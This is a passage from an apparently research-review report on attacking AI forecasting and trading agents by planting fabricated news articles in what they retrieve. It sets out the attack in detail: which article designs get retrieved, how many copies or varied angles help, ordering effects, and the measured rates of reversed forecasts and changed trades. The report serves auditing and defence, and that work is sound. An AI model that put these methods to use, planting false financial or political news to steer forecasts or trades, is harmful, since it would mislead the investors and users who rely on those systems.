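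The planted articles differed in quality. Lu and Zhang had the small Qwen model write theirs, and it occasionally made mistakes, such as citing a team's record before the season had begun. They expect that such errors lowered their estimates. Zhang and Stadie used stronger models that took no part in the forecasting, searched the web to confirm that each invented event was false, and reviewed the articles by hand. They also used an article about shares only if it moved a separate model's forecast in the intended direction. Their results on shares therefore apply to an attacker who tests an article before publishing it. Such testing is easy, but an untested article might work less well.

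The archives differ even more in size. If Lu and Zhang's articles are spread evenly over time, any 60-day window holds about two million, while Zhang and Stadie's retriever selects from a few thousand passages. A planted article competes with far fewer others in the smaller archive, so its exposure there may not predict its exposure on the open web.

### How faithful the rebuilt systems are

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater whose agents choose each search based on what the last one returned. Search is hard to remove from this system because its forecasts are much worse without it. On 64 live prediction-market questions, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

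The supervisor in this design looks for points on which the ten agents disagree and runs further searches to settle them, which can include checking an agent's factual claims. A final step corrects for language models' tendency to hedge towards 0.5:

p′ = p^α / (p^α + (1 − p)^α), with α = √3 ≈ 1.73

This correction is the same as raising the odds to the power 1.73. It turns 0.60 into 0.67 and 0.40 into 0.33, so if an attack moves the average from 0.40 to 0.60, the published forecast moves by 0.34 rather than 0.20. Near the ends of the scale, the correction shrinks moves instead, so a move of 0.10, from 0.05 to 0.15, becomes about 0.04. It never takes a forecast across 0.5, so two systems can have the same reversal rate but very different probability shifts purely because of this step. A tester should record the forecast both before and after it.

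The Grok system is much simpler. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that xAI gives the model the question, tools for searching the web and posts on X, and a Python environment for calculations.

Zhang and Stadie, one of whom also worked on the original AIA report, replaced all live search in their rebuilt versions with a frozen archive and left out code execution. Using a frozen archive may matter especially for the AIA Forecaster, because Alur and colleagues combined a commercial search provider with an internal collection of high-quality news. A planted article might never get into that collection, but the rebuilt system searches an archive that already contains it.

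Some deployed systems also have a safeguard that these tests leave out. Bastani and colleagues report that Cassi's forecaster compares its answer with the market price and has a model review any large disagreement. A poisoned forecast of 0.95 against a price of 0.09 would trigger such a review, although nobody has tested whether the review would correct the forecast. Anyone auditing such a system should leave this safeguard on.

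### Forced context and own retrieval

Zhang and Stadie ran each attack under two protocols, because a forecaster can resist an attack either by not finding the planted article or by not believing it. The forced-context protocol measures what a system does once it has read the article. They put the article at the top of a five-passage context, followed by the four highest-ranked genuine passages. For the AIA and Grok systems, they put it first in the first set of search results that each agent received.

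In the own-retrieval protocol, they added the article to the archive and let the system search as usual. The results then depend on whether the system retrieves the article and whether the article changes its forecast, which is closer to what a real attacker would achieve. A low reversal rate under this protocol alone can be falsely reassuring, because it may only mean that the retriever missed one particular article, and an attacker can write another.

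The forced-context results have their own bias, because they place the planted article first in a short list, which is the best position for an attacker. Lu and Zhang used only their forecasters' own retrieval and split the results by the position of the highest-ranked planted article. The average shift was 0.26 when that article came first and 0.08 when it came between seventh and twentieth.

### What each control rules out

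Language models give different answers from run to run, so an attacked forecast will often differ from a clean one even if the article had no effect. Alur and colleagues found that single forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.1182, compared with 0.1140 for the mean of ten. Lu and Zhang measured this variation by running each clean forecaster twice. For the basic Qwen forecaster, the two runs differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of the forecasts crossed 0.5 between runs.

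Subtracting that 0.06 from the average probability shift would be a mistake, because random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel over 500 questions. They do not cancel in the reversal rate, which counts only crossings in one direction. A forecast of 0.48 may well come out at 0.52 on the next run by chance, and an attacker who wanted YES would seem to have succeeded. On share questions, Zhang and Stadie found that a second clean run reversed 17% of forecasts.

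Repeat runs can't show whether any new document would have moved the forecast, whatever it argued. Lu and Zhang tested this by adding five placebo articles per question, which a model wrote to give equal weight to both sides. These raised the basic Qwen forecaster's probabilities by 0.036 on average. The five articles arguing for YES raised them by 0.215, so the net effect was 0.179. Articles arguing for NO lowered them by 0.097, but the net effect was 0.133 because the attack also had to offset the increase caused by adding articles.

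These corrections are accurate only if the placebos favor neither side. The one that Lu and Zhang print for Tether reports subpoenas and a reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion, so it does not give equal weight to both sides. If many placebos lean towards YES in this way, subtracting their effect makes attacks for YES look weaker than they are and attacks for NO look stronger.

Zhang and Stadie use "placebo" to mean a second clean run, but they also test the equivalent of a placebo article by replacing the planted article with a genuine one from the same two weeks. The genuine article changed the decision about a third as often as the planted one. This rules out newness and position as the main explanation for the planted article's effect. However, the genuine article, unlike the planted one, usually wasn't written to bear on the question. A true report of an equally dramatic event might,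 and should, move the forecast just as far. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a strong, targeted claim more than the effect of its being false.

When the system does its own searching, runs that missed the planted article give another baseline. With the retriever that found it most often, exposure on share questions was about 15%. Opposing forecasts reversed in 76% of cases when the article was in the context and 20% when it was not. The overall rate should then be roughly

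0.15 × 76% + 0.85 × 20% ≈ 28%

Without any attack, the figure would have been about 20%, so the article accounts for only about eight of the 28 points. This baseline is imperfect because the retriever is more likely to miss an article on a heavily covered question, where the forecast may also be more stable. Here, though, the baseline is close to the 17% from repeated clean runs, which is reassuring.

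A researcher who chooses questions, thresholds and measures after seeing the results can make almost any attack look strong. Zhang and Stadie chose theirs before each run, though outsiders can't yet verify this because they plan to release the configuration files only on publication. They also set a rule for repeating their main result on separate ForecastBench questions about shares: the effect would count as the same if the new 95% interval included the original 82%. The new rate was 72%, with an interval from 60% to 84%, so it passed. However, a small test passes this kind of rule more easily because its interval is wider.

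Zhang and Stadie computed their intervals by resampling whole questions. The main result on shares combines 1,440 forecasts, but these cover only 163 questions, and all forecasts on a question involve the same planted article. Treating the forecasts as independent, a common error, would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

### Why the archive has to be frozen

Both studies used questions that had already resolved, which saves months of waiting but requires keeping the forecaster from seeing anything published after the as-of date. Many researchers have relied on a search engine's date filter for this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (first released in February 2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested whether such filters work.

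Researchers took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched Google for pages from before each question opened, collecting about 100 pages per question. A language model then scored each page from 0, for no useful later information, to 4, for revealing the answer. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

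Later information got through in several ways:

- A missile-tracking page from 2017 passed a 2021 cutoff although its owners had kept adding launches until 2023.
- An article from 2016 had a sidebar of related stories, one of which reported a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the date printed on a page would not have helped.
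- A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, which effectively answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much this inflates accuracy, using 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages at all, and 0.108 with the pages containing major clues or answers (their abstract gives 0.10). The comparison is deliberately stark, because an ordinary search would mix a few leaked pages with many clean ones. The same model judged the leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way in both steps.

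Alur and colleagues found a much smaller problem in their own system. They estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked later information, and removing every suspect result changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a testing framework with a leakage rate below 1.5%. A low rate per result can still affect many questions. If 1.65% of results leak at random, about 81% of questions with 100 results will have at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that share.

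In a poisoning test, leakage of later information can make an attack look less effective, as well as making the forecaster look more accurate. Suppose a planted article says that Tether has failed, and the search also returns a page from a year later that describes Tether as solvent. The forecaster will probably reject the article, but on the forecast date the later page would not have existed. Live search results also change between the clean run and the attacked run, so the tester can't be sure that the planted article caused the difference in forecasts. A frozen archive solves both problems if the tester has removed later information from it, and it lets the tester run the attack without publishing false news on the web.

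Lu and Zhang dated each article by when the crawler saved it, because the publication dates in their collection ran from 1995 to 2029. They checked 10,000 retrieved articles and found none saved after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie removed passages that stated later outcomes before freezing their archives. They also asked the models, without sources, about events after each as-of date, because a model that learned an outcome in training would spoil the test as a leaked page would. In the check on prediction-market questions, Grok 4.20 knew one of 18 outcomes and the other models knew none. Removing that question and four with flawed articles left the reversal rate at 74%.

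## Testing whether the planted article is retrieved

A planted article can change a forecast only if it enters the model's context, so the first thing to measure is how often that happens. This rate also varies far more between systems than their response to the article. In Zhang and Stadie's tests on share questions, every model that read the article followed it in at least three quarters of the cases where its own forecast had pointed the other way, but systems found the article on their own in anywhere from 2% to 90% of runs.

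However, a high retrieval score doesn't guarantee a large effect on decisions. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) describes an attack that plants false news for an agent trading Bitcoin. The attack scored 69% on the paper's measure of retrieval but changed only 27% of the agent's decisions. A rival method, LIFE, had the highest retrieval score of all the attacks but changed the fewest decisions.

### Exposure by system

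These are Zhang and Stadie's rates for one planted article on share questions, with each system doing its own searching:

| System | How it searches | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | One search by embedding, keeping five passages | 2% |
| Iterative | Up to three searches, with reasoning in between | 3% |
| Corrective | One search, after which the model drops passages it grades as incorrect | 3% |
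| Multi-query | Three queries written by the model, with the results merged into five passages | 4% |
| Hybrid | One search by embedding and by keyword, followed by a reranker | 15% |
| AIA Forecaster | Ten agents, each making up to six searches | 88% |
| Grok system | Eight runs, each making up to six searches | 90% |

The first five rates cover 183 questions. The last two cover 60 of these, on which the hybrid system's rate was 17%.

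The hybrid system takes the top 50 passages from an embedding search and the top 50 from BM25, the keyword method, and merges the two lists by giving each passage a score:

score = 1/(60 + rank by keyword) + 1/(60 + rank by embedding)

Suppose a planted article ranks third by keyword and thirtieth by embedding. It scores 1/63 + 1/90, or about 0.027. A genuine article that ranks fifth by embedding but misses the keyword list scores 1/65, or about 0.015. The dense system would keep the genuine article and drop the planted one, but the hybrid system ranks the planted one higher. The hybrid system then sends the best 20 passages to a reranker, which chooses five. In Zhang and Stadie's explanation, keyword matching and reranking both favor an article written about exactly the company and event in question. When ranked by embedding alone, that article is one of many passages about the company.

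*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) recommends hybrid retrieval as a defense. Thornton planted pairs of documents, tuned to match a query's embedding, in a collection of posts about computer security. Embedding search retrieved both documents in 38% of 50 attacks, while hybrid search never retrieved both. The pairs failed against hybrid search because they did poorly on keywords. A natural news article does well on both embeddings and keywords, so this result doesn't show that hybrid search would block one. When the attacker tuned the documents for both kinds of search, hybrid search retrieved the pair in 20% to 44% of trials. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, it retrieved every pair even without the extra tuning. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, but it is a good reason to test a retriever with natural articles as well as tuned ones.

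Exposure also depends on what else is in the news. The hybrid system's rate was 7% in the June archive and 29% in the July one. It averaged 28% on prediction-market questions, but only 5% on those asking whether a price would be above a certain level, because many genuine price reports ranked above the planted article. A test that uses only heavily covered questions will therefore make a forecaster look safer than it is on obscure ones.

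### Why many searches find the article

If each search had an independent 17% chance of finding a planted article, twelve searches would find it at least once in about 89% of runs (1 − 0.83¹² ≈ 0.89). The AIA Forecaster's ten agents can make 60 searches between them, but these searches are not independent, because the same query always returns the same passages from a frozen archive. Extra searches help the attacker only if their wording differs enough to bring up different passages.

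The agents' searches differ. Each search builds on the last, so the agents' paths can diverge a lot within one run, as Alur and colleagues note. This helps a forecaster find evidence that a single query would miss, but it also makes it likely that at least one agent will search for the topic of a planted article. In the Disney case, a search about box-office takings might miss the invented fine, but a search about regulators would probably find it.

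Varying the wording of the queries is not enough on its own, since the multi-query system retrieved the planted article only 4% of the time. That system searches by embedding and keeps only five results from its three queries combined, so other results can still displace the planted article. An agent in the AIA or Grok system runs the hybrid search each time and reads everything its searches return, about 22 passages in total.

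The AIA Forecaster's supervisor, which can run its own searches, read the planted article in 78% of runs. A search meant to check a claim can return the same article the claim came from.

In the 88% and 90% figures, the article counts as retrieved if just one agent or internal run finds it, so an auditor should also record the share of agents exposed to it. Results were similar on other questions. The AIA Forecaster found the article in 92% of runs on prediction-market questions. On ForecastBench questions about stocks a week ahead, the two large systems found it in 95% of runs and the single-retrieval systems found it in 4%.

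### Why Lu and Zhang found 84%

Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieved 84% of the planted articles, while Zhang and Stadie's dense system found the planted article in 2% of runs, although both searched by embedding alone. The first figure is a share of articles and the second is a share of runs, but this explains little of the gap. Lu and Zhang planted five articles per question in this test, and the average could be 84% only if the forecasters retrieved at least one planted article for at least 84% of the questions.

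Archive size doesn't explain the gap either. Lu and Zhang's articles competed with far more genuine text, which should have lowered their rate. Three other differences probably matter more:

- **Passages kept.** Lu and Zhang's retriever returned 20 articles and Zhang and Stadie's dense system five. The best-placed planted article had an average rank of 3.4, so it would often have made a list of five as well. The longer list mainly let in the others.
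- **Queries.** Lu and Zhang searched with five generated queries and the question itself, so an article written to bear on the question had several chances to match.
- **Closeness to the question.** Lu and Zhang's writing model saw the question and had to support a particular answer to it. A false report of Tether's bankruptcy matches a question about Tether's insolvency very closely, and little genuine news will match it as well. A false report of a fine is a much less direct match for a question about Disney's share return, and it competes with everything else written about Disney that fortnight.

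Neither study varied these one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

A bias towards machine-written text is a less likely explanation. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections containing human and machine versions of the same passages. Retrievers trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages ranked the machine versions higher on almost all the collections. BGE, the family of embedding models that both forecasting studies used, was biased towards machine text on seven collections and towards human text on the other seven. But its strongest bias towards machine text was on financial questions, so anyone auditing a financial forecaster should include some planted articles written by people.

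Zou and colleagues found that keeping more passages dilutes planted text, but a longer list can also let in a planted article that ranks eighth, which a list of five would have excluded. A tester who reports only exposure will see this added risk but miss the dilution.

### What the relevance filter does

Lu and Zhang's forecasters rate articles' relevance on a six-point scale. Planted articles averaged 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4. The basic forecaster's cut-off is 4, so the typical planted article passes and the typical genuine one fails. Of the five planted articles per question, about 4.2 were retrieved and 4.1 passed the filter.

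Language models tend to rate generously. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models grade search results that people had already graded on a four-point scale. The models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the people had, and only 5% to 12% lower. Summarizing a passage also tended to lower its grade, even when the meaning stayed the same. General leniency would raise the scores of genuine articles too, so it can't explain the gap between 5.8 and 3.4. The simplest explanation is that the planted articles were more relevant. The filter is told to judge how relevant an article is, but not whether it is true.

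A stricter filter can therefore increase the attacker's share of the context. This seems to have happened in Lu and Zhang's paper, but by much less than their comparison suggests. Their calibrated forecaster requires a rating of at least 5 and keeps at most five articles, of which 3.7 on average were planted. They compare this with 4.1 out of 10 for the basic forecaster, which would be a rise from 41% to 74%. But 10 is the most the basic forecaster can keep, and it probably kept fewer. Elsewhere in the paper, a version that makes one forecast per kept article, plus one with no article, makes about seven forecasts. That implies about six kept articles, so the basic forecaster's planted share was probably already around two thirds.

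### Copies and varied accounts

The two studies seem to disagree about whether publishing more articles helps an attacker. Lu and Zhang found that forecasts moved further as the number of planted articles increased from one to ten. Zhang and Stadie increased the number from one to eight, using paraphrases of the same article, and exposure on the hybrid system rose only from 21% to 28%, which could be due to chance.

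In another of Zhang and Stadie's tests, on 44 questions, one article had an exposure of 25%, and so did four versions that told the story in the same way. Four articles that approached the same invented event from different sides, such as company earnings or the wider economy, raised exposure to 59%. That is nearly as well as four independent attempts would do, since four separate 25% chances would give 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. The similar versions didn't raise exposure because they match the same searches and fail on the same ones. The varied articles shared no more words with the question than the original did, so keyword matching doesn't explain the gain.

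Lu and Zhang gave each article one of eight editorial angles, including a breaking report, an analysis and a regional reaction, so their articles already varied. Their forecasters also retrieved so many of the articles that exposure could rise only slightly. In their tests, extra articles probably worked mainly by taking up more of the context.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed this displacement directly in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They planted documents containing the query in two small scientific and medical collections. When they went from one planted document to five, exposure stayed at 100% in one collection and rose from 89% to 91% in the other. In the first collection, however, the share of queries with any relevant genuine document in the top ten fell from 65% to 55%. They also tried a reranking method that penalizes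 passages for resembling each other. Exposure didn't change, which makes sense because removing duplicates still leaves one copy.

### Measuring exposure on a private archive

An auditor should work on a frozen copy of the archive. Each planted article needs an identifier that the auditor can trace but that is hidden from the retriever and the model. Whoever writes the articles should know the forecasting question but not the system's queries, which a real attacker would not see. If the writer can revise an article after seeing where it ranked, the test simulates a stronger attacker, and the auditor should report those results separately.

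The most useful record follows each article through the system. For every search, the auditor logs the query and the article's rank, even if it is well below the cut-off. The auditor also records whether the article passed the reranker and the relevance filter, how many agents read it, and whether it reached the supervisor. If the queries are fixed, the auditor can run them once and use the ranks to estimate exposure for lists of 5, 10 or 20 passages. The auditor has to rerun agents for each list length, because the passages they read affect what they search for next.

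Sung and colleagues' measures of whether relevant genuine evidence was still retrieved alongside the planted text, and whether a document planted for one question was returned for another, are worth adding. Documents can be returned for the wrong question when an auditor plants articles for many questions at once. With one retriever, 81% of queries returned a document planted for them, but 97% returned some planted document. The cleanest design is to add the articles for one question, run that question, and then remove them.

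The auditor should also vary how closely the articles match the question. On long scientific queries, Sung and colleagues found that documents containing two of the query's significant words (about 20% of those words) reached the top ten for 40% of queries. Documents containing four reached it for 90%. Their documents were deliberately crude and their collections small, so a news archive will give different numbers. Still, a test that uses only very close matches will probably overstate how often the system would retrieve a less closely matched article.

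Testing retrieval is cheap. Zhang and Stadie paid about $0.003 per question for a single-retrieval forecast and $0.26 for a run of the AIA Forecaster, so running the larger system five times on each of 100 questions would cost about $130. Repeated runs matter because agents choose different searches each time, but they don't replace more questions. If the system doesn't retrieve the planted article for any of 60 independent questions, the true retrieval rate could still be as high as 5% at 95% confidence.

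### What a frozen archive leaves out

This test comes close to measuring the real risk for a company that searches only its own documents, provided the auditor also checks who can add documents. On the open web, exposure is roughly the chance that the search service indexes the article in time, multiplied by the chance that the forecaster then retrieves it. The test measures only the second chance, because an article planted in a frozen archive is always indexed. If a search service indexed half of such articles in time, an 88% exposure rate in the test would become 44% on the open web.

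Zhang and Stadie's rebuilt systems used the researchers' own retriever to search a few thousand passages. A commercial search service has a far larger index and can also rank by a site's reputation, and both differences could keep a new site's article out of the results. Other differences favor the attacker. Outlets may republish a press release, the attacker can rewrite an article that ranks badly, and live searches also reach pages where any user can post. The rates on the live web could therefore be higher or lower than 88% and 90%.

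Zhang and Stadie did not run a live test because it would have meant publishing false financial news. An auditor can collect some of the data such a test would provide by posting accurate articles on a new site and recording how long they take to appear in the forecaster's search results and how high they rank.

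## Measuring how far the forecast moves

A model that reads a planted article usually follows it. When Zhang and Stadie put one at the top of the context, 82% of the stock forecasts that had opposed the article changed direction, as did 74% of the opposing forecasts on prediction-market questions. Without the article, only 17% of stock forecasts reversed on a re-run, and only 5% of prediction-market forecasts reversed when the system ran its own search and didn't find it. The stock figure is probably higher because many stock forecasts start close to zero, where a small change can reverse them.

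The planted article changed 64% of decisions about shares, compared with 22% for a genuine article in the same position. On market questions, the figures were 52% and 17%.

Forecasts for shares often moved only slightly, which reversal rates don't show. The planted article moved the median forecast by 1.0 percentage point and the genuine one by 0.2. One point is below the 1.5-point minimum that Zhang and Stadie set for most five-day questions, so some reversals could be weak forecasts that crossed zero. To check, they looked at 83 questions on which the clean forecast opposed the article and was large enough to act on. A single article reversed 76% of these forecasts, and only 8% shrank to "no call", so the attack evidently isn't limited to weak forecasts.

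### Differences between models and questions

| Model | Share forecasts reversed | Market forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | not tested |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% | 74% |

Grok 4.20 looks unusually easy to move on shares but ordinary on market questions, so one column of this table isn't enough for a buyer to rank models. How a single-retrieval system uses its model made little difference. The five designs fell between 78% and 85%, and the one that grades passages and can discard them was at 84%.

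The subject of the question mattered more. A planted article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts on politics and 83% on economic releases, but only 51% on sports, possibly because a team's known strength limits how much a single report should change its chances. Nobody has tested this explanation. Once in the context, the article also reversed 88% of opposing forecasts on questions about price levels, which Zhang and Stadie had expected to resist the attack.

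The effect was weaker over longer horizons. On ForecastBench questions about shares, one article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next 7 days and 54% of those for the next 30. The intervals for these figures overlap, with only 37 companies in the sample, but the rate fell in every system tested. The largest fall, from 95% to 39%, was in the rebuilt Grok system. Lu and Zhang found a similar difference between forecasting sites. Five articles arguing for YES shifted forecasts by 0.193 more than placebos did on Polymarket questions, but by only 0.125 more on Metaculus questions. They point out that Metaculus questions have longer horizons and also more detailed resolution criteria, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

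### How the effect grows with more articles

Lu and Zhang varied the number of planted articles per question, using the basic Qwen forecaster and an attacker who wanted a YES forecast. One article reversed 56% of opposing forecasts, three reversed 70%, five reversed 74%, and ten reversed 89%. The first article added 0.13 to the average shift, the next four added about 0.02 each, and the last five added about 0.01 each. An attacker who can publish only one article therefore gets about half the shift that ten would produce.

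These figures include the effect of adding any new document, which was large for this forecaster. Five balanced placebo articles moved 30% of the forecasts that had been below 0.5 to above it, so the claims in the planted articles account for about 44 of the 74 points. Lu and Zhang ran the placebo test only with five articles. If a single placebo reverses between 12% of forecasts, the rate in a clean re-run, and 30%, the rate for five placebos, the net figure for one planted article is between 26 and 44 points.

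With five articles, the results for all three forecasters were:

| Forecaster | Attacker wants | Shift | Shift net of placebo | Reversed | Reversed, net of placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Qwen | YES | 0.215 | 0.179 | 74% | 44 points |
| Basic Qwen | NO | 0.097 | 0.133 | 62% | 45 points |
| Basic Qwen | Opposite of clean forecast | 0.286 | 0.195 | 69% | 46 points |
| Calibrated Qwen | YES | 0.290 | 0.221 | 77% | 54 points |
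| Calibrated Qwen | NO | 0.077 | 0.147 | 65% | 41 points |
| Calibrated Qwen | Opposite of clean forecast | 0.346 | 0.233 | 73% | 50 points |
| Hermes | YES | 0.157 | 0.127 | 76% | 45 points |

The net shifts run from 0.127 to 0.233, though the paper's abstract and text give slightly narrower ranges. Some individual shifts were much larger. The basic forecaster's probability that Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune* fell from 0.95 to 0.15 after it read articles arguing for NO, but the question resolved YES. This shift divided the odds by about 108, the same factor as in the Tether case.

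Zhang and Stadie found no such growth on frontier models. On the 83 questions where the forecaster had a definite opposing view, three planted articles reversed 76% of forecasts, the same share as one. The two results are compatible. In Zhang and Stadie's test, the single article was already at the top of a context of five passages, so adding more could make little difference. In the other study, the system had to find the article and then read it alongside several others, and each extra planted article took up more of the context. When planted articles made up at least 75% of what the forecaster kept, the average shift was 0.39. That figure probably overstates the effect of crowding, because planted articles are most likely to dominate on questions with little genuine news, where forecasts may already be easier to move.

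### The stricter forecaster

The attack moved the calibrated forecaster further than the basic version, with a net shift towards YES of 0.221 compared with 0.179. The calibrated forecaster's sceptical instructions and stricter relevance filter should have made it harder to mislead, and it did forecast better on clean news.

Lu and Zhang blame the filter for raising the attacker's share of the context, though that share probably rose only from about two thirds to three quarters. The instructions also have a gap, because they allow a large move away from the base rate when reports describe "concrete, confirmed developments", as fabricated news reports do. They warn against single-source reports, but five articles don't look like a single source.

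The calibrated forecaster moved further partly because it started lower. It averaged 0.39 on clean news, compared with 0.49 for the basic one, so it had more room to rise. After the attack they averaged about 0.68 and 0.70, so the planted articles had removed almost all of the caution that the stricter design added. Room to move can't explain the results of the NO attacks, where the calibrated forecaster started closer to zero and so had less room to fall, but still had the larger net shift.

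### Planted articles that disagree

An attacker may want to make a forecast useless rather than push it in one direction. Zhang and Stadie tried this by planting two articles with opposite implications, expecting the forecaster to become uncertain. On their 41 questions, 68% of clean forecasts were too small to act on. That share fell to 30% with one planted article and 31% with two opposing articles. With two opposing articles, the median forecast was nearly twice as large as the clean median.

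However, the attacker lost control of the direction. Forecasts moved in the direction of the first article in 44% of cases, compared with 86% when it was alone. For one question, about the five-day return on Texas Instruments shares, the clean forecast was a rise of 0.6%. The researchers then added one article about an invented supply deal with Apple and another about an invented antitrust suit. The forecast was a rise of 4.0% when the deal was listed first and a fall of 6.5% when the suit was. Order rarely mattered this much. Across all the questions, being listed first gave an article an advantage of about 9 percentage points, and which article the forecast followed depended mostly on the articles' content.

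### From one article to the published forecast

The results so far mostly assume that the model has read the article. When the hybrid system did its own searching, it reversed 76% of opposing share forecasts if it found the article and 20% if it did not. At 15% exposure, that comes to about 28% overall, only 8 points more than without the article. A system that reacted the same way but had 90% exposure would reverse about 70%, or 50 points more than without the article.

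The rebuilt multi-agent systems have exposure of about 90%. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the reversal rate with the article forced into the context, and the second is the rate when the system searched for itself:

| System | Shares | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 80% / 33% | 51% / 16% | 88% / 31% | 83% / 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 54% / 33% | 31% / 22% | 63% / 63% | 62% / 46% |
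| Grok system | 93% / 41% | 33% / 26% | 77% / 74% | 69% / 57% |

The single-retrieval system and the AIA Forecaster have the same end-to-end reversal rate, 33%, but for different reasons. The single-retrieval system found the article in only 17% of runs, so most of its reversals are noise. The AIA Forecaster found it in 88% of runs, and averaging makes its forecasts steadier. When Zhang and Stadie took the median of eight runs of the hybrid system, a clean re-run reversed only 9% of forecasts. Most of the AIA Forecaster's reversals therefore come from the article.

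The same calculation predicts most of the market results well. For single retrieval on politics, exposure was 33%, which gives 0.33 × 88% + 0.67 × 5% ≈ 32%, against a measured 31%. The calculation fails badly for the large systems on shares. The Grok system's 90% exposure and 93% forced reversal rate imply a reversal rate of at least 84%, but the measured rate was 41%. This is probably because a run counts as exposed if any of the eight internal forecasts finds the article, whereas the forced test shows it to all eight. An auditor who multiplies exposure by the forced reversal rate will therefore overestimate the effect unless most of the internal forecasts find the article.

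### What averaging dilutes

With the same three models, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposing share forecasts in the forced test, while single retrieval reversed 80%. Most of the protection comes before the AIA Forecaster averages its ten agents' forecasts. The planted article changed 60% of decisions in the single-retrieval system, 39% for one AIA agent, and 34% for the final forecast. An agent reads about 22 passages instead of five, so the article is a smaller part of its evidence. This accounts for 21 points of the 26-point drop from 60% to 34%, and combining the agents accounts for about five.

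Averaging offers little protection because the agents' errors aren't independent. Suppose ten agents each predict a rise of 1%, but any agent that follows the article instead predicts a fall of 3%. If three follow it, the mean drops to −0.2% and the forecast reverses. A median would stay positive until half of them followed it, so it protects better when only a few agents are affected. A median would have made no difference in the Disney case, where seven of the Grok system's eight internal forecasts predicted a rise on clean news and seven predicted a fall after the attack.

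The choice of model also matters more than the design of the system around it. When run on Grok 4.20, the AIA Forecaster reversed 96% of opposing share forecasts, the Grok system 93%, and single retrieval 97%. Extra passages reduce a planted article's effect only if the model weighs them against it.

The AIA Forecaster's supervisor rarely changed the outcome. When the system ran its own searches on share questions, the supervisor overrode the average in 15 of 180 runs. In 11 of those 15, it moved the forecast towards the planted article.

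### Experiments on trading agents

A trading agent turns its view into a decision to buy, sell or hold, so researchers can count changed decisions instead of changed probabilities. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) put fabricated text directly into the context of an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, and covered 15 American stocks. The text changed 62% of decisions on average. None changed in 150 re-runs without the fabricated text, partly because they had set the model to give nearly identical answers each time. Two short false reports, one about an arrested chief executive and one about a finance chief's resignation, changed the decision on every stock in every run. With the larger GPT-4o, some kinds of false text changed no decisions, but false factual reports still changed 93% of them.

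The result depended heavily on what the agent would otherwise have done. A panel of fake technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would have held and 12% when it would have bought. False good news also changed more decisions than false bad news. A report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions and a report of weak earnings changed 22%, probably because an agent that owns no shares often does nothing on bad news anyway. A test of a trading agent therefore has to cover different starting positions, just as a test of a forecaster has to include questions where the forecast has room to rise or fall.

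Wang and Saxena also compared ways of combining agents. The attack still succeeded 74% of the time when agents debated as peers, but only 9% of the time in a hierarchical design. In the hierarchical design, the false story still appeared in an intermediate agent's output, but the trader agent at the end did not act on it. This result is more encouraging about final decision-makers than the AIA supervisor's record, but it covers only one type of agent making a three-way choice.

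In the Bitcoin experiment in *AutoRedTrader*, planted news made up 69% of the retrieved items and changed the agent's decisions on 16 of 60 trading days (27%). The first percentage is a share of items, not of the days on which the agent saw false news, so the difference between the two doesn't necessarily contradict the results above. A rival method with a higher retrieval score changed nine decisions, only seven fewer.

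The false items were also subtler, because most were small edits to genuine news. The agent could weigh them against prices and its own memory. When the researchers gave it a summary of recent market history, the attack changed 11 decisions instead of 16. But this attacker could also alter the agent's instructions, which someone who only publishes articles can't do. When the attacker couldn't alter the instructions, the attack changed 14 decisions.

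An attack can change an agent's trades without reducing its returns. The agent in *AutoRedTrader* earned 23.5% on clean news and 22.3% under the strongest attack, but between 40% and 53% under three weaker ones. The test covered sixty days of one volatile asset, which is too little data to separate the attacks' effect from chance.

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measured financial losses over a longer period of 14 months. Its trading system combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of headlines, and the attacker altered genuine headlines on a single day. Human readers could not see the alterations. One kind stopped the software from matching a headline to the right company, and it made the main model misread headlines 99% of the time. The other added hidden text that reversed a headline's tone, and it made the model misread headlines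 67% of the time. This attack tests how software processes text more than whether a false report can mislead a model, so these rates are weak evidence about planted articles. The financial result is still useful. The one day of altered headlines cut total returns by about 3% on average and annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points. The system remained profitable, so its owner might never have noticed the attack.

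## Why models defer to retrieved text about future events

When asked about the past, a model may reject a false article that contradicts what it learned in training. Research on such conflicts helps explain why models so readily accept a planted article about a future event, whose outcome they can't have learned.

### When memory contradicts a document

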